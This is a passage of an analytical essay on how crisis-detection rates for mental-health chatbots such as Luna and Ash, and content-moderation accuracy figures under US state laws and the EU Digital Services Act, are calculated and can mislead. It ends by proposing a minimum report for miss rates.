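By the rule of three, Luna could still fail on up to about 3% of messages like these. For any single group of 20, the upper limit is about 14%. Neither limit applies to other kinds of messages or to long conversations. Both assume that the language model used as the judge recognised every bad reply.

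Luna's reply could pass without referring the user to help, because it usually needed only 6 out of 8 points for detection, empathy, safety action and tone, and safety action was worth 2. For passive suicidal thoughts, the average safety score was 1.35 out of 2, so at least seven of the 20 replies lost safety points. October Health considers lower scores appropriate where gentle questions suit the user better than an immediate referral. That may be right, but many readers would take "100%" to mean that Luna referred every user to help.

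In the same test, the detector caught only 29 of the 100 messages. This detector is OpenAI's moderation software, which Luna uses to intercept explicit crisis messages. Its recall was 29%, or at most 36% if the 20 ambiguous messages don't count as crises. Luna handled the other 71 messages in its own replies.

October Health also seems to have understated Luna's average score by using the wrong denominator. It reports 6.99 out of 9, but the component scores it lists add up to 7.99. The 6.99 leaves out the ninth point, for avoiding harm, so it is out of 8.

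Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. Stamatis and colleagues ran about 66,000 tests on Ash and several OpenAI models before turning to real conversations, but the tests used only 100 written prompts and two scripted conversations, each repeated 100 times per model.

### What a rise in referrals can mean

Suppose the operator in the running example shows a helpline banner for every flag and publishes the number of banners each month. The table shows how different changes would affect that number.

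| Change | Referrals | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,790 | 200 | 20% |
| Twice as many users | 21,580 | 400 | 20% |
| Twice as many crises among the same number of conversations | 11,580 | 400 | 20% |
| Lower threshold | 50,900 | 50 | 5% |
| Higher threshold | 1,499 | 500 | 50% |

Doubling the number of crises raises referrals by only 7%, because most referrals are false alarms. Crises would have to become nearly 15 times as common to double referrals on their own. Dividing referrals by conversations would remove the effect of a growing user base, but a reader still couldn't tell a change in the threshold from a change in the users.

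The operator that misses half of all crises reports the fewest referrals. If the public takes a high number of referrals as a sign that a product is dangerous, operators have a reason to raise their detection thresholds.

Some referrals go by design to people who are not in crisis. Anthropic designed its banner to also appear when a user asks how to help someone else or works on fiction with significant themes of suicide. Ash's banner can appear when a user mentions a past suicide attempt but is not currently at risk. These choices are reasonable, but because of them, and because one person may see many banners, the number of referrals is a poor estimate of the number of crises.

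The number of misses an operator finds depends on how thoroughly it searches. In the running example, an operator that reads 500 unflagged conversations will usually find no misses, while one that reads 49,500 will find about ten. If both publish only the number of misses they found, the more thorough operator looks worse.

### The Ash audit, batch by batch

The Ash audit is one of the few published studies with enough counts for a reader to redo the calculations. Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. In the September batch, psychologists read every conversation that the app's own detector had not flagged but the judge model had flagged in at least one of its four checks. In the December batch, they read such conversations only if the judge had flagged them in at least three checks.

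| | September | December | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge often enough to count | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the detector | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as crises the detector missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, no crisis resources from the chatbot | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Detector's miss rate, if all its catches were real | 13% | 18% | 15% |

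The stricter rule makes the two batches hard to compare. The share of the judge's flags that the detector caught rose from 52% in September to 70% in December, mainly because the December flags included far fewer harmless conversations. The detector's estimated miss rate also rose, from 13% to 18%, but that increase is small enough to be due to chance.

The drop from three failures to none is also weak evidence of progress. If failures were equally likely in both months, all three would occur in September one time in eight. The review rule used in December may have missed some failures. In one of the September failures, the only sign of self-harm was a two-letter abbreviation in the user's last message. The judge could easily flag such a conversation in only one or two of its four checks, and in December no psychologist would have read it.

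### Three failures and five rates

Depending on the denominator, the same audit gives failure rates from 0.015% to 15%.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ÷ 20,000 conversations | 0.015% | Known failures among all conversations, most of them harmless |
| 3 ÷ 800 judge flags | 0.38% | Known failures among the judge's flags, including false alarms |
| 3 ÷ 536 presumed crises | 0.6% | Crises in which neither the detector nor the chatbot offered resources |
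| 3 ÷ 80 confirmed misses | 3.75% | Crises missed by the detector in which the chatbot also failed |
| 80 ÷ 536 presumed crises | 15% | Crises missed by the detector |

Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38% rate, which doesn't measure any user's risk. If the judge had raised another 800 false alarms, that rate would have halved with no change in Ash's behaviour. The 0.6% rate is the best estimate of how often a person in crisis got no resources, but with only three failures, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.6%.

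The 15% miss rate assumes that all 456 of the detector's catches were real crises, which nobody checked. If only half were real, the miss rate would be 26%. Psychologists also read 600 random conversations for the same study, and their results suggest that many of the catches were not real. They found a crisis in six, which would mean about 200 crises in 20,000 conversations, or about 430 at the top of the interval. Both figures are well below 536, the total if every catch were real. Since the detector missed at least 80 crises, its miss rate would be at least 40% if there were 200 and at least 19% if there were 430. Although these estimates assume that the psychologists applied the same standard to both samples and that the users were similar, 15% is probably too low.

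Psychologists in the audit did not read any of the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag, so Stamatis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. If one in 1,000 of those conversations contained a crisis that got no resources, the total would be 22 failures instead of three. The audit doesn't rule out that number or a much higher one. The separate sample of 600 gives an upper limit of 0.50% of conversations, but that would allow 100 failures in 20,000.

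Insel, a psychiatrist who used to direct the US National Institute of Mental Health, repeats the 0.38% in *Chatbot Safety*, giving 3 out of 800 as the share of "false negatives", and calls the data reassuring. He notes that the figure is a lower bound, but he describes the 800 as conversations flagged as high risk without mentioning that psychologists had found 264 of them harmless. Excluding those 264 raises the share to about 0.6%, which is also low, so his conclusion may still be right for the system as a whole, though it would be harder to defend for the detector alone.

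The paper's claim that Ash failed far more often on written tests about suicide and self-harm than in real use also depends on the denominator. Failure rates on the tests ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%. Every test prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, while nearly all of the 20,000 real conversations did not. The failure rate in real use is 0.6% per crisis, slightly above the lowest test rate. The 11.27% is the share of suicide-related questions that Ash answered directly, including some low-risk ones that it could safely answer. The tests also ran without Ash's detector. The tests and real use differ too much for these results to show which has the higher failure rate.

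### Referral counts in state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, but it does not require them to report a miss rate. Operators must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. They send the reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online.

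The law does not require operators to report how many users or conversations they had, so readers can't turn the count into a rate. It also doesn't specify whether the count covers only Californians. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but don't have to report how well those methods work. The report may include only the listed items, so an operator that wants to disclose its miss rate would have to publish it elsewhere.

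According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to submit to regular independent audits. Counting how often the chatbot brought up suicide would have measured a kind of failure, whereas a referral is usually the intended response. None of these requirements is in the final law. In the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the industry group TechNet objects that reporting and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose AI models without much benefit to users.

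Even the original version of the bill didn't require operators to estimate how many crises their detectors missed. Its audits were meant to check compliance with the bill, and an auditor might have done that without reading any unflagged conversations.

*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the differences between similar laws that Oregon and Washington passed in 2026. Oregon requires a public report by 31 December each year that includes the number of referrals, and Washington requires operators to post the number on their websites and in their apps. Washington's definition of self-harm for detection includes eating disorders, so an operator that followed each state's law separately could report more referrals in Washington for the same users.

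No referral counts are due yet. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and California's reporting starts on 1 July 2027.

Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, writes that nearly a dozen states now require chatbot operators to detect suicidal thoughts, and that most of these laws include some reporting. Hanson argues that operators will struggle to report accurately because language models often miss passive suicidal thoughts. This seems to confuse the accuracy of the report with the accuracy of the detector. An operator can count its referrals exactly even if its detector misses most crises. The count is misleading only if someone reads it as the number of users in crisis, or as evidence that the detector works.

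### Accuracy and recall in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires rates as well as counts for content moderation in general, not specifically for crises. As Wei and colleagues objected, the law leaves "accuracy" undefined. The more specific *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system and describe how they calculated them. Its instructions also list the miss rate and the "false omission rate", another name for the elusion rate, as separate measures that platforms may discuss.

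But the instructions ask for these figures "for automatically removed content". Precision can be calculated from removed content alone, but recall also requires counting the violating content that stayed up. The regulation doesn't specify how platforms should find that content.

The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight large platforms. Most platforms reported near-perfect results, but YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements.

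Together, the three rates indicate how common violating content was in the cases each platform tested. If *a* is accuracy, *P* precision and *r* recall, then the share of violating items is

$$p = \frac{1-a}{(1-r) + r(1-P)/P}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of errors, both misses and false alarms, per violating item. The last column of the table shows the results of applying this formula to the platforms' figures.

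| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
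| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

These shares are rough, because the published figures are rounded and may be averages over several systems. But it is hard to believe that 96% of TikTok posts break the rules. TikTok, X and Pinterest probably measured recall on content someone had already picked out as suspicious. Such a test leaves out violations nobody noticed, so Facebook's recall of 52% may well be more realistic than TikTok's 93.8%.

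Snapchat's figures of 95% recall, 94% precision and 84% accuracy can't all describe the same cases. If there were 1,000 violating items, 95% recall means the system would remove 950 and miss 50. At 94% precision, it would also wrongly remove about 61 harmless items. If the test included no other harmless items, the system would be right in 950 of 1,061 cases, or about 90%. Any harmless items it correctly left alone would raise accuracy further, so accuracy couldn't be as low as 84%.

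YouTube would have had the same 98.9% accuracy if it had removed nothing. If the recall figure is correct, the system caught about three in every 2,000 violating items. It is unclear why recall is so low, but the figure may reflect an unusual definition more than a failing system.

Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that the Digital Services Act mostly requires the wrong measures. He writes that the regulation on reporting formats did not address how to define them. That is only partly right, since the regulation explicitly names precision and recall. But it does not specify which cases a platform should test, and the table suggests that platforms chose very differently.

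### The case for counts

Counting referrals or removals, unlike calculating rates, doesn't require agreement about what qualifies as a crisis or a violation. Davy recounts that in 2019 a group of independent experts urged Facebook to publish precision and recall. The company replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally. The objection was convenient for Facebook, but it had some merit because clinicians often disagree about suicidal users.

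Counts are also easier to check where a second record exists. EU platforms must submit each moderation decision to a public database as well as publishing totals in their reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their terms of service. For Facebook, the database had 184 million decisions and the report 172 million. For YouTube, leaving out advertisements, the database had 0.17 million and the report 30 million. The comparison reveals a problem that an outsider couldn't have found from a percentage, though it doesn't establish which total is right.

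There is no public database of crisis referrals that readers could use to check an operator's published total. A regulator could compare the total with the operator's internal logs, but the public would have to trust the published figure.

Third, counts show scale. Even a failure rate of 0.015% would mean 1,500 failures a month for a service with ten million monthly conversations.

Small counts also show how little evidence a rate can rest on. Stamatis and colleagues describe each of Ash's three failures and regard them as edge cases. In one, the chatbot gave no helpline number but urged the user to contact another person, and the user agreed. Some readers would not call this a failure, and excluding it reduces the number of failures by a third. They could not work that out from the 0.38% rate alone.

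### The case for rates

The main argument for rates is that readers can't tell from a count alone whether a detector is good. Davy gives the example of Meta, which took action on 66.6 million items of nudity and sexual content in one quarter in late 2024, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users might have posted more of it, or Meta's software might have become better at finding it or begun removing innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the extra actions were probably wrongful. Without a figure for precision, Davy couldn't tell how many.

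Wei and colleagues note that removals of hate speech can rise because of more hate speech, more moderation or a change in policy. Outsiders could calculate recall, they add, if platforms published how common violations are, how much content there is in total and how much violating content they removed. For a crisis detector, the equivalent figures would be an estimate from a random sample of how common crises are, the total number of conversations and the number of flags that turned out to be real crises.

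Rates are also necessary for comparing services. A chatbot with a million users will make fewer referrals than one with a hundred million, even if its detector is much better.

A rate with the wrong denominator misleads as badly as a count can, and readers may be less suspicious of it. Someone who reads that YouTube removed 30 million items knows that this number doesn't measure quality, but may think that an accuracy of 98.9% does. In the Ash audit, the headline percentage was confusing, and the counts made it possible to correct it.

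The best solution is to publish both the numerator and the denominator. Readers can then calculate the rate, choose a different denominator, work out an interval and spot mistakes. For example, the Ash paper gives the number of conversations that psychologists read as 343, but its two batches add up to 344. That error is harmless, but the same kind of check shows that Snapchat's reported accuracy is impossible.

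### A minimum report

A reader needs eight pieces of information to interpret a miss rate. The table shows how the operator in the running example could report the audit in which reviewers found ten misses.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation |
| Period | 1 to 31 March, with the same detector and threshold throughout |
| Sampling design | All 10,790 flagged conversations and a random 49,500 of the 989,210 unflagged ones |
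| Numerator | 10 misses in the sample, which scale up to about 200 |
| Denominator | About 1,000 crises: 800 confirmed among the flags, plus the estimated 200 misses |
| Reference standard | Two clinicians read each conversation without knowing whether the detector had flagged it, and a third settled disagreements |
| Result and interval | Miss rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 31% |
| Never examined | 939,710 unflagged conversations, anything users deleted before the audit, and suicidal users who wrote nothing about it |

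The operator should also publish the number of false alarms, here 9,990. If a chatbot can offer help when the detector fails, the operator should publish a second numerator that counts the crises the detector missed and in which the chatbot offered no help.

The last item in the table is the easiest to leave out and often matters most. The Ash paper includes nearly everything else, but a reader who doesn't notice that psychologists didn't review the 19,200 other conversations could take three failures as the total. October Health could add that its test included no long conversations and no clearly harmless messages, so the test can't measure how often Luna treats ordinary sadness as a crisis.

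Small operators that can't afford to have clinicians read 49,500 conversations could still publish the other figures. A company that has read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found no misses can report that result and the upper limit of 0.1% on its elusion rate. One that has read none can write "not measured" next to the miss rate, which is more informative than a referral count with no explanation.

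California's restriction applies only to the report that operators send to the Office of Suicide Prevention. Operators could publish the other figures on their own websites, next to the protocol that the law requires them to post.
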